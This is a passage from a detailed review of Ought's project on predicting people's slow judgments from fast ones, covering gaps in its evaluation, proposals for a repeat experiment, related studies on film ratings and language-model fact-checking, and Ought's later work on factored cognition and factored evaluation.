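A model that used both the truth and other people's answers might have beaten either approach, but the team didn't test one. Knowing the truth would probably help most with questions that nobody has answered yet, where the regression has no answers to predict from.

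### Predicting by hand

Weak results could mean that the models missed a pattern or that there was little to find. When Carey and McGrath predicted slow judgments by hand, they did only about as well as a simple model.

This is evidence against the idea that the results were weak because the models missed an obvious pattern. If Alice had always moved from 60% to 90% when she had time to calculate, for example, two people who knew the project well would have had a good chance of noticing.

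The models may not have been close to the best possible performance. People are bad at combining thousands of scattered numbers, so both predictors could easily have missed a weak tendency that only shows up across hundreds of judges. Ought also doesn't report how many judgments the predictors made predictions for, what their errors were, or which model they matched. The model matters because matching the regression on Fermi questions would be a much better result than matching nearest neighbours under heavy masking.

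Asking judges the same questions twice would give a more useful limit on how accurate a model could be. If Alice says 70% one week and 40% the next without learning anything new, no model can reliably predict which answer she will give. Evans and colleagues don't report such a test, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error a better model could have removed.

### Gaps in the evaluation

Other researchers could still carry out several of the missing checks with the data and code that Ought published.

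Evans and colleagues don't report error bars or the size of the test set. If the test set contained a tenth of the slow judgments, or about 620 for Fermi questions and 270 for political statements, the standard error for always answering 50% would be at most about 0.005 and 0.008, respectively. The regression's gain of 0.040 on Fermi questions is large by comparison, but its gain of 0.014 on political statements could more easily be due to chance. Differences between two models are more reliable than these figures suggest, because both are tested on the same pairs. But answers from the same person or to the same question aren't independent, which makes the results less certain.

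The table has a few signs of noise. Matrix factorization did slightly better on Fermi questions under heavy masking than under light masking, and the ordinary neural model had its best score on political statements under heavy masking. Removing information shouldn't normally help, so differences of 0.001 or 0.002, including the regression's lead over matrix factorization on political statements, probably mean very little.

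The models' scores are harder to interpret without a baseline that simply repeats the judge's fast judgment as the prediction of the slow one. On Fermi questions, if that baseline's error were well below 0.098, Alice's fifteen-second judgment would be a better predictor of her slow judgment than any of the models. If the error were near 0.138, her fast judgment would be of little use as a direct substitute for the slow one, though it might still be useful as an input to a model.

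No test used only unseen questions. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a model relying only on human answers can't generalize to questions nobody has answered. On such questions, the regression would have to fall back on a general average and would lose most or all of its advantage over 50%. A recommender system faces this problem whenever someone uploads a new lecture.

The most important omission is calibration, because Ought had set out to make well-calibrated predictions. Squared error measures how close predictions are to the judge's answers, but it doesn't show whether a model can identify which of its predictions are likely to be wrong. Suppose a model predicts that Alice, one of the judges, will answer 50% on two statements. Every judge is unsure about the first and stays at 50%. On the second, half the judges end up at 0% and half at 100%, and the model can't predict which answer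 Alice will give. The expected squared error is zero for the first statement and 0.25 for the second. A cautious system should consult Alice about the second statement, but it would need more than the 50% prediction to identify it.

A calibration test would require each model to give a range as well as a single number. If the ranges were meant to contain 90% of the slow judgments, the team could count how many fell inside. A Bayesian regression can produce such ranges, but Evans and colleagues report only the squared error of its predictions. Ought also wanted models to stay calibrated in situations unlike their training. A random test set could not have tested this, because it contains the same kinds of questions and judges as the training data.

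## How a repeat of the experiment should differ

Evans and colleagues proposed remedies for most of the faults they found. Each remedy has a drawback, and several would draw on the same limited hours of human work.

### Tasks that reward hours of work

Because slow judgments differed so little from fast ones, the team recommended a task that takes more thinking and research, and in which a little more work gives a slightly better answer. If extra work is unlikely to help, people won't want to do it unless the pay is high. Gradual improvement would also let researchers ask for judgments at many intermediate times.

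Political statements often lack this property. *The Case for Assessing Claim Difficulty in Automatic Fact-Checking* (Singh, Das and colleagues, 2021) found that, on average, fewer than 10% of the websites PolitiFact cited for a claim appeared among the top 50 Bing results for it. The searches found no direct evidence on the claim that more than 300,000 slaveholders were fighting in the Union army when Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, and PolitiFact turned to historical data. A volunteer could search for hours on a claim like this without getting closer to an answer.

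Checking a lecture for errors is more promising. Suppose a judge estimates what share of a long lecture's factual claims are wrong by checking claims picked at random. If 20% are wrong, the estimate will typically be off by about 18 percentage points after five checks and 9 points after twenty. But if each check takes ten minutes, twenty take more than three hours. Fifty lectures would take about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work.

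### More answers from each judge

Fifty answers per judge is a reasonable target, though. To separate real differences between judges from noise, Evans and colleagues recommended collecting much more data per person. The Spearman-Brown formula, which test designers use to decide how long a test should be, gives a rough idea of how much:

*R* = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of one answer as a measure of a judge's skill, and *R* is the reliability of the average over *n* answers. *R* is also the expected correlation between judges' average scores on two different sets of *n* questions. The table uses an *r* of 0.05, which is a planning assumption. Researchers could estimate the real value from Ought's published data.

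| Answers per judge | Reliability of the average | Longest time at the Fermi limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 0.21 | 21 minutes |
| 10 | 0.34 | 43 minutes |
| 50 | 0.72 | 3 hours 33 minutes |
| 100 | 0.84 | 7 hours 5 minutes |

With five answers, the median on ThinkAgain, a judge's score would mostly reflect luck. With fifty, the ranking of judges would be fairly stable.

Getting fifty answers from each person wouldn't have required more data in total. The volunteers gave about 6,190 slow Fermi judgments, enough for 124 people to answer fifty questions each. If those people had all drawn from the same 500 questions, any two of them would have shared five on average.

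Keeping people for three and a half hours would be difficult, since half of the volunteers stopped after five questions or fewer. A new team might have to pay judges, which would bring back the problem of people secretly looking up answers to Fermi questions. It could also recruit people who have a reason to stay, such as students on a forecasting course.

Reducing noise would lower the number of answers needed. The technical report suggests practice questions, clearer wording and tasks that keep people fully engaged. If these changes raised the reliability of one answer to 0.10, about 24 answers would be as reliable as fifty at 0.05. Some PolitiFact statements could be worded more clearly. Singh and colleagues give the example "Midtown crime is up by 30 percent the last quarter", which doesn't identify the city or the year. Adding those facts would help, but removing every ambiguity would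 also remove the interpretation that made the task resemble legal or academic work.

Even fifty answers wouldn't show much about a judge's strengths in particular subjects. Five subjects would get only ten answers each, and the reliability for each subject would be only 0.34 if the same assumption holds. To learn that Alice's hunches are good on geography and poor on film budgets, researchers would need either a narrow set of subjects or hundreds of answers from her.

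### Richer answers and personal questions

Evans and colleagues also wanted answers more informative than a probability on a yes-or-no question. They suggested a number on a scale, a choice among many categories, or a written response such as a film review. The share of false claims in a lecture would be one such answer. Richer answers are harder to predict, and researchers who use written reviews must also decide when a predicted review is close enough to the real one.

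Another proposal was to ask people for judgments that depend on more than the facts. Someone reviewing a non-fiction book, for example, considers both whether it is accurate and whether they learned anything from it. The failed machine-learning papers task was meant to ask for this kind of judgment. Such questions would give judges a lasting reason to differ, but researchers could no longer check whether extra time made the answers more accurate, or pay people for being right.

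A study of film ratings comes close to the original idea. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens, a film site run by GroupLens, asked members how they expected to rate films they said they hadn't seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares these guesses with later ratings. Members ignored 98.8% of the three million requests but made 26,020 guesses. Ratings made at least a day after the guess gave 551 pairs from 277 members, with a median gap of 58 days.

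| Predictor | Correlation with later rating | Average miss, in stars |
|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Nearest neighbours, by film | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 |

The combined model used the other machine predictions together with facts about the film and the member. Adding the member's guess to it reduced the mean squared error by 26%. Adding summaries of the member's earlier guesses about other films gave no detectable improvement.

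The Ought models lacked the judge's own fast judgment for about 80% of the test pairs. The film results suggest that this judgment may have been the most useful input for predicting personal ratings, and that quick guesses about other items don't replace it. A repeat should report results separately for predictions made with and without that judgment.

Ought had also hoped that a model could learn when to trust a quick guess. MovieLens members said how sure they were of their guesses, and the surer ones were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.77 for the two highest levels of certainty and 0.52 for the two lowest. But letting the model give more weight to confident guesses brought no detectable improvement. Chen and colleagues found that members were surest about films they expected to love or dislike, so their certainty added little information beyond how extreme the guess was.

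The guess had less of an advantage in some comparisons. It put two of a member's films in the right order 72% of the time, compared with 64–67% for the three trained models, a difference that could be due to chance. On old films with many ratings, the models did as well as the members or better. A new data set of slow judgments would lack that long history of ratings, so quick guesses might be especially useful there.

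Judgments in the Fermi and Politifact tasks changed with further thought or research, but these ratings changed because the member had presumably watched the film since guessing. Members also chose what to watch, and later rated 10.2% of the films they had guessed at five stars, compared with 0.6% of those they had guessed at one star. The guess still predicted ratings better than the alternatives when Chen and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for this, but the results come only from film enthusiasts who were willing to answer. A closer test would have researchers rate a paper after a minute with the abstract and again after a day's reading.

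### Recording how people reach a judgment

The technical report's last proposal was to record the steps of deliberation, by having people make their reasoning explicit or by logging their web searches. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well language models can imitate individual evaluators, collected both spoken reasons and activity logs.

Thirty-two professional annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies. In one task they chose the more helpful reply, and in the other the more harmless one, with "neutral" as a third option. Each task had 21 annotators, who each made 100 comparisons while software recorded their clicks, scrolling and pauses. They then watched a replay of their own session and explained each choice aloud. Four language models received examples of one person's past choices, up to eight at a time, and predicted that person's choices on 60 other comparisons.

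The results below are averages over the four models and the different numbers of examples. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Information about the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past choices and activity logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past choices and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

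Examples that included the annotator's spoken reasons helped most. In the setting the researchers recommend, one model given eight such examples reached 58.1% accuracy on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, which was 9.9 and 5.8 points better than the same model without examples. Accuracy was about three to four points lower when the examples came from other annotators, so some of the benefit came from using the person's own examples. But overall the predictions were not significantly better than always choosing the person's most frequent answer. So the models had learned something about individuals, but perhaps no more than a count of their past answers would show.

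Explaining a choice also took about five minutes, while making it took just under a minute. The logs took no extra time, but they tended to make the predictions worse. He, Qi and colleagues think summaries, such as how long someone spent on each reply, might work better than a raw list of events. A list of the web pages a judge opened while checking a political claim might also be more informative than mouse movements, since it would show what evidence the judge had seen.

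This study didn't collect both a fast and a slow judgment of the same item, so it can't show whether a record of someone's thinking helps predict how their view will change. Each annotator chose once, in under a minute, and then gave reasons, which may partly be rationalizations. Asking annotators to choose again after the five minutes of review and explanation would have been a small addition and would have allowed a first test. Having people explain their thinking while they decide would give a more direct record, but could change the decision.

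### Far more questions, and models that can read them

None of the 2018 models with published results used the wording of the questions. Evans and colleagues thought that a language model might learn which questions people find hard if it had millions of them, and that collecting mostly fast judgments would limit the cost. One fifteen-second judgment on each of a million Fermi questions would take about 4,200 hours, compared with 71,000 hours for complete four-minute sessions. They said it was not yet known how well such a data set would work for predicting slow judgments.

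This remedy is less urgent with today's language models, because they learn from huge amounts of text before they get any of the judges' answers. A model that has learned roughly how far London is from Amsterdam can estimate whether 371 miles is close to the true distance, and so whether people are likely to be unsure. It can do this even for a question nobody has answered, which the hierarchical regression could not.

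How accurately such models answer is a separate question. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims, using the site's six ratings. They scored the models with macro F1, on which a perfect score is 1. For each rating, F1 combines the share of the model's uses of that rating that are correct with the share of the claims PolitiFact gave that rating that the model identifies. Macro F1 is the average over the six ratings.

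Relying on memory alone, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Among versions that reason at length before answering, those that improved gained only 0.06 on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, including the verdicts, the best standard model scored 0.90. The newest models in the test date from March 2025, so the low scores are a poor guide to current systems. The gain from search is also hard to interpret, because finding a published verdict is much easier than checking a new claim.

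A similar problem can affect models without search, which may have memorized the outcome. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, removed names from 2,554 claims in another fact-checking collection and asked a language model to judge them from memory. The share of true claims it labeled true fell from 42% to 13%, although overall accuracy dropped only from 71% to 68%. For example, the model rated the claim that Russia had developed a vaccine against COVID-19 as certainly true, but rejected it once the names were removed. Removing names also removes facts that anyone would need to judge a claim, so memory may not explain the whole drop. But results for a control model that couldn't have learned the outcomes in training moved in the opposite direction.

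A repeat of Ought's experiment would be safest with new statements that PolitiFact hasn't yet rated. Judges could then answer before PolitiFact publishes the ratings that serve as ground truth. The repeat would also need new judges, because the 2018 volunteers' answers have been in a public repository for years, and a current model may have trained on the judgments it is supposed to predict. Researchers would have to monitor the new judges, since some might paste questions into a chatbot and submit its answers instead of their own.

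*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 fairly small open models on 529 Fermi questions, with the models' extended reasoning switched off. The models came within a factor of about three of the correct answer on 12–34% of the questions and missed by a factor of more than a hundred on 30–63%. Larger models that reason at length may do much better.

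More usefully, they found that averaging thirty answers from the same model typically reduced its error by only 1.7%, because the model made nearly the same mistake each time it answered a question. Different models also tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that thirty runs of a language model can replace thirty people, whose mistakes may vary much more.

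*LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) tested language models on Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, and found that the ranges they gave for their answers were too narrow. A model could correct this fault and still be poorly calibrated about a judge's answers. For example, it might be rightly certain that Romney's claim is false when Bob gives it a 70% chance of being true. The Clairvoyant predictor showed that knowing the truth is not enough to predict a judge's answers. A language model in a repeat should therefore receive Bob's fast judgment and some of his past answers along with the question.

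### Baselines and a rule for stopping

The new experiment should include several comparisons that were missing in 2018:

- a prediction that simply repeats the judge's fast judgment
- a prediction based only on how that judge usually answers
- a language model that sees the question but nothing about the judge
- a model trained only on slow judgments that took the same total human time as the mixture of fast and slow ones
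- a second slow judgment of the same question by the same person, some weeks later

The MovieLens data give an idea of how consistent people are. In 1,444 cases where members rated a film twice, typically three years apart, the ratings had a correlation of 0.86 and were identical 49% of the time. With factual questions, the team would have to withhold the correct answers until after the second round, which would delay the feedback that ThinkAgain offered its volunteers as a reward.

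A team could also decide before the pilot what results would make it stop. Suppose 30 judges answer fifty Fermi questions each, which takes at most 106 hours, and then repeat ten of them a month later. The team might stop or change the task if any of these things happens:

1. Slow judgments differ from fast ones no more than two slow judgments of the same question differ from each other.
2. The judges' average errors on one half of their questions have a correlation below 0.25 with their errors on the other half.
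3. No model predicts slow judgments better than repeating the fast ones does.

The team chooses the thresholds and can work out their consequences in advance. If one answer has a reliability of 0.05, the two halves should correlate at about 0.57. By the usual approximation, the correlation in a pilot of this size would then fall below 0.25 only about 2% of the time. If the judges didn't differ in skill, it would still reach 0.25 about 9% of the time. A team that cared about differences in taste rather than skill would apply the same test to the judges' ratings.

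In the 2017 pilot, squared error on political statements tended to rise with time, which was already some warning about the task. Accuracy still improved, so a rule based on accuracy alone would not have excluded it.

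## Why Ought set the project aside for factored cognition

Ought committed to regular reviews only when the project was ending. In its progress update of 16 July 2018, Ought concluded that the team had done a lot of work for relatively little scientific gain. Andreas Stuhlmüller, one of the technical report's seven authors, had spent about 400 hours on the project. The volunteers' answers would have taken about 790 hours in total if they had used all the time allowed, but they probably used much less. The project was meant to reduce the need for slow human judgments, but the researchers may have spent more time on it than the volunteers spent answering.

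Ryan Carey surveyed the other team members about what had gone wrong. Ought then planned to spend more time at the start of its next academic collaboration discussing the project's goals and how they fitted into its larger plans, and to decide every month whether to continue, change course or stop. Evans had presented the pilot results in December 2017, so monthly reviews from then on would have given the team about half a dozen chances to reconsider.

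Ought still thought the underlying problem was important. It stopped because it had another project in which it hoped to study the problem better.

### Two projects at the same time

Ought was already working on factored cognition before the July update, so the update was not simply a switch from one project to another. In *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace* (2017), Stuhlmüller considered how machine learning could help people think. In March 2018, Ought published a review of ways to split thinking into small pieces and chose one to build. By July it had released two prototypes. Mosaic was a web app in which a user could break a question into a tree of smaller ones. Patchwork was a command-line program designed to support several users and extensive automation.

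In a talk that May, Ought (2018) had called factored cognition its "current main project." The two projects also shared people. Andrew Schreiber helped build Mosaic and co-wrote the technical report on slow judgments, and Owain Evans sat on Ought's board.

Ought put its smaller project on predicting slow judgments on hold because it considered factored cognition, its main project, more relevant to its goals. The decision wasn't based on better results from factored cognition. By July, Ought had run only informal factored cognition experiments with one user at a time, and it admitted that it should have tried basic experiments with several users by then.

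### Splitting up one question

In factored cognition, each person has a workspace with one question and a scratchpad. They can answer the question, take notes, or ask sub-questions, which go to other people in their own workspaces. Each person sees only their own workspace and the answers to their sub-questions.

The earlier Fermi comparison about coins and Canada shows how this could work. Four imaginary people have to decide whether the weight in pounds of $600 worth of quarters, multiplied by the area of Canada in square miles, is less than 328,000,000:

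| Person | Question | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli | What is the most that $600 worth of quarters could weigh? | There are 2,400 quarters, and each surely weighs less than 10 grams | 53 pounds |
| Farah | What is the largest that Canada's area could be? | Canada is not much bigger than the United States, which has about 3.8 million square miles | 5 million square miles |
| Gus | What is 53 times 5 million? | Multiplication | 265 million |
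| Dana | Is the product less than 328 million? | Even the highest estimate is below the limit | Yes |

Dana asked the other three questions and combined the answers. Gus didn't need to know that his numbers were about coins or Canada. If Eli had found his question too hard, he could have asked someone else how many quarters there are in $600. Ought's talk includes a similar example, in which people estimate a quantity from upper and lower bounds on its parts.

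Ought planned to limit each workspace to a short time, such as 15 minutes, and to give it a budget that the person working there could divide among sub-questions. If something was too long to fit into a question, people would include a pointer to where it was stored. Someone could then ask why a book's main character crashed a car and include a pointer to the book instead of its text.

The ThinkAgain website recorded three probabilities when a volunteer answered the coin question, while a workspace records each action a person takes and everything they could see at the time. Ought wanted to train models on these workspace records, so that a model given Dana's question would generate a request for upper bounds like hers.

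The simplest form of automation is to reuse a person's action when an identical workspace comes up. The next step is for a model to imitate people in new but similar workspaces. The model must also recognize when it can't predict what a person would do, because mistakes add up. If a model takes 200 actions and gets each one right 99% of the time, it has about a 13% chance of making no mistakes, assuming its errors are independent.

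This is why Ought wanted calibrated predictions. In the talk, Ought described Predicting Slow Judgments as an attempt to study this problem in isolation, and said it had already struggled to make non-trivial predictions from the data.

Accurately predicting single actions would still not have been enough. Some of the trees Ought had in mind grow exponentially, for example when people consider every possible phrase in a paragraph. Automating 90% of the actions in such a tree leaves far too many for people to do. A model would have to replace whole branches by predicting what a group of people would conclude after splitting up a question.

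### The argument for waiting

Ought's reasoning in July 2018 comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Ought's long-term reason for predicting slow judgments was to automate steps of thinking in factored cognition.
2. Fermi comparisons and political statements were stand-ins for those steps.
3. What researchers learn from a stand-in may not apply to the setting they care about.
4. The factored cognition project would produce data from that setting.
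5. Ought should therefore wait for those data before doing more work on prediction.

The argument applies mainly to Ought, because better lecture recommendations and approval-directed agents don't depend on factored cognition.

The worry about stand-ins was reasonable in Ought's case. The technical report recommended collecting far more answers from each judge so that a model could tell judges apart. But in Ought's plans for automating factored cognition, it didn't matter which participant had taken an action. The talk treated all participants as essentially identical, which Ought knew was false, so that a model could learn one general way of acting from everyone's records. Much of the effort needed to repair the ThinkAgain data would have gone into telling judges apart, which this plan didn't require.

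There was also a good case for first fixing the testbed that was easier to run. A Fermi comparison takes one person about four minutes, a script can generate new ones, and Evans and his collaborators had already worked out what was wrong with their data. If a model can't distinguish its reliable predictions about a single probability from its unreliable ones, it seems optimistic to expect it to do so when people can write any sub-question they like.

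But the actions in factored cognition might be easier to predict. Many workspaces would contain something as simple as Gus's multiplication, and a model could learn that step without knowing what people believe about Canada. Failure on Fermi comparisons was therefore only weak evidence that automation would fail in factored cognition. Evans and colleagues also acknowledged that progress on predicting slow judgments might be difficult with the methods of the time, which was a reason to wait regardless of the data a team used.

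Given its own goals, Ought was probably right not to collect another set of Fermi and Politifact judgments. But its argument is less convincing as a reason to stop all work on calibration. Running the missing calibration check on the existing data would have taken far less than 400 hours, and a method that passed would have been worth trying on workspaces later.

### The first group experiments

In July, Ought planned to test factored cognition with about five people and a human manager who would hand out the work. Managing the work was harder than expected, so Ought automated the scheduling. In the last two months of 2018, it ran seven one-hour sessions in Mosaic, each with 7–10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations.

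In all but one session, the participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test. They usually had 90 seconds per workspace. Questions that take one person 5–10 minutes took at least 1–2 hours when the group split them up, so the participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

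If the two ranges correspond, splitting up a question made answering it take about twelve times as long. Ought had begun its work on prediction because slow judgments were too expensive to collect in large numbers, so this was a drawback of waiting for data from factored cognition. But splitting up a single question also produces many training records. At 90 seconds per workspace, one person can complete 40 workspaces in an hour, compared with about 14 Fermi comparisons if they use all the time allowed.

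The 90-second limit forced people to split up their work, but it also made them rush, which may have made the questions harder than necessary. Ought became more optimistic about limiting how much people could read and write, for example to 400 characters per workspace. It also introduced "oracles," participants with full background information and unlimited budgets. Oracles answered sub-questions that the group could clearly have split up, so that the others could work on those it was less clear they could split up.

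Ought also built a simpler app called Relay, in which people worked on the same problem one after another. Each person had ten minutes and then left notes for the next. The problems were mathematical programming puzzles from the website Project Euler. 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles. They solved four of the puzzles.

The low success rate, four puzzles out of 40, is hard to interpret as a measure of split-up work. The average puzzle received seven attempts, or about 70 minutes of work, and 15 puzzles received fewer than five attempts. Some participants couldn't have solved these puzzles on their own. Participants sometimes left bugs in the code, and they needed several attempts to learn to leave things in good order for the next person instead of trying to get as far as possible. Ought doesn't report how many puzzles the same people would have solved alone in 70 minutes,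 so the result doesn't show how splitting up the work affected the success rate.

The Mosaic and Relay experiments took about 100 participant-hours. Ought called them exploratory and didn't intend them as substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. It tentatively thought the approach seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard." The Future of Life Institute, which had funded the work on slow judgments, also gave Ought $225,000 over two years for factored cognition.

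### From producing answers to evaluating them

Until March 2019, participants broke a task into pieces and completed them, which Ought called factored generation. Ought then had them break down the evaluation of finished answers instead, which it called factored evaluation. If the task is to list the nouns in a sentence, for example, participants in factored evaluation decide which of two proposed lists is better instead of making the list themselves.

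One reason for the change was the size of the trees, since completing an interesting task in pieces took an enormous number of steps unless oracles filled in whole branches. It also seemed wasteful to rebuild an answer from small pieces if an expert or a machine-learning system could already produce a good one. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku solution that takes an hour to find but that anyone can confirm.

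Ought's remaining reason was that training a model on a record of what people did shows it one good way to act, but not how bad a different action would be. A model that can't copy people exactly needs to distinguish small departures from serious mistakes, and it can learn to do this from judgments about which answer is better.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer for the website Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read it each proposed an answer, but one was honest and the other was trying to get a plausible wrong answer accepted. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question produced another pair of answers for a different judge to evaluate in the same way, until a judge chose an answer without asking anything further. The experts could say anything they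 liked but couldn't invent quotations from the review.

By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working a total of over 150 hours a week on Ought's experiments, according to an Ought summary. That is more time in one week than participants spent on all the Mosaic and Relay experiments of 2018. Ought still hadn't shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer.

The size of the trees remained a problem. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without settling the original question. Ought responded with a version of the game in which the two experts agreed to explore only one branch of the tree.

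Participants also came up with strategies that depended on the rules of the game or on the music reviews, while Ought wanted strategies that would work for open-ended questions in general. Ought had raised a similar objection to Fermi comparisons. Reading comprehension was also a stand-in, but a closer one, because it at least tested whether people could split up the work.

### Checking arguments one step at a time

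Ought then tried a simpler experiment with arguments that were complete from the start (*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought, 2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then used smaller claims and quotations to argue for the claim, whether or not it was true. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument.

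Each judge saw only one step of an argument. One judge might estimate the probability of a smaller claim based on a quotation. Another would assume all the smaller claims were true and estimate the probability of the main claim. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

The experiment compared three versions of each argument:

| | Main claim only | Main claim with quotations | Main claim with smaller claims and quotations |
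|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Always answering "false" would have been right 51% of the time. Ought based its analysis on 49 arguments, but the results for the two simpler versions add up to 51, apparently because they include two arguments that lacked enough judgments for the longest version.

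The longest version did well at rejecting false claims, which mattered most to Ought. But it also rejected more than half of the true ones, partly because every step had to pass. The longest arguments averaged 4.2 steps, so if a sound step passes 85% of the time, a sound argument passes about half the time.

These accuracies are probably too high, because Ought chose the rule for passing a step after seeing the judgments. For the longest version, the best rule was to reject a claim if almost any judge gave any step less than a 23% chance. Accuracy fell to 59% under a more ordinary-looking rule, which required the 25th percentile of the judgments to be above 50%, and to 55% with the median and a threshold of 75%. Ought acknowledged that its results were sensitive to these choices and that they didn't show whether the longest arguments were really better than those with quotations alone.

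The judges disagreed widely about the same steps. They also tended to believe what they read, and on average gave most steps more than a 50% chance of being true even when the claim was false. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats." The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from other parts of the review but not from any short quotation. The opposing expert could use only quotations, so could not explain the mistake.

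A larger tree might have helped with this claim, though Ought hadn't tested that. An ordinary reader would have needed only the review. Splitting up an evaluation can remove the context that makes a mistake obvious, and it isn't clear how often more steps can replace that context.

### Whether Ought returned to slow judgments

Ought had said it would resume work on prediction when it could use data from factored cognition. The argument-checking experiment produced 2,722 judgments, about a tenth as many as ThinkAgain had collected. Each came with a written explanation, as Evans and his collaborators had suggested. But Ought doesn't mention asking the judges for a quick estimate before their considered one, so there is no obvious way to use the data to test whether fast judgments predict slow ones.

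At the end of 2018, Ought wasn't actively working on any machine-learning projects, though it had begun collaborating with William Saunders on using machine learning for amplification. Its machine-learning work in 2019 came closer to the original purpose of the prediction project. Ought trained GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, to break down questions the way people do. One question was how many cells an adult frog of a particular species has. A person would divide the frog's volume by the volume of one of its cells, and the model had to produce the same steps.

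The questions resembled Fermi comparisons, but the model predicted the steps people would take to answer a question instead of what they would conclude after several minutes. Its steps matched the human ones 15% of the time on questions held back from training. On a separate set of questions that required web searches, a system built around GPT-2 answered about 30% correctly. Ought considered these results weak initial evidence that the approach was promising.

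After ending its factored evaluation experiments in late 2019, Ought turned to Elicit, a tool for forecasts that depend mainly on human judgment. In November 2020, Ought still wanted machines to think as people would if they knew more and had more time, a goal close to predicting slow judgments. But it planned to have Elicit imitate the reasoning users recorded in the tool and learn from their feedback, rather than from pairs of fast and slow judgments.

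Ought continued to work on splitting up reasoning after it set the prediction project aside. In a later question-and-answer session, *AMA*, Ought described Elicit as a research assistant built by supervising the process of reasoning instead of its outcomes. Ought's project page *Factored Cognition* lists a September 2022 tutorial on writing programs that combine several calls to a language model.

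Ought didn't report another attempt to predict slow judgments from fast ones in its updates from December 2018 to November 2020. On its page about the project, Ought lists ThinkAgain as discontinued and describes the work as a first step, using the past tense.
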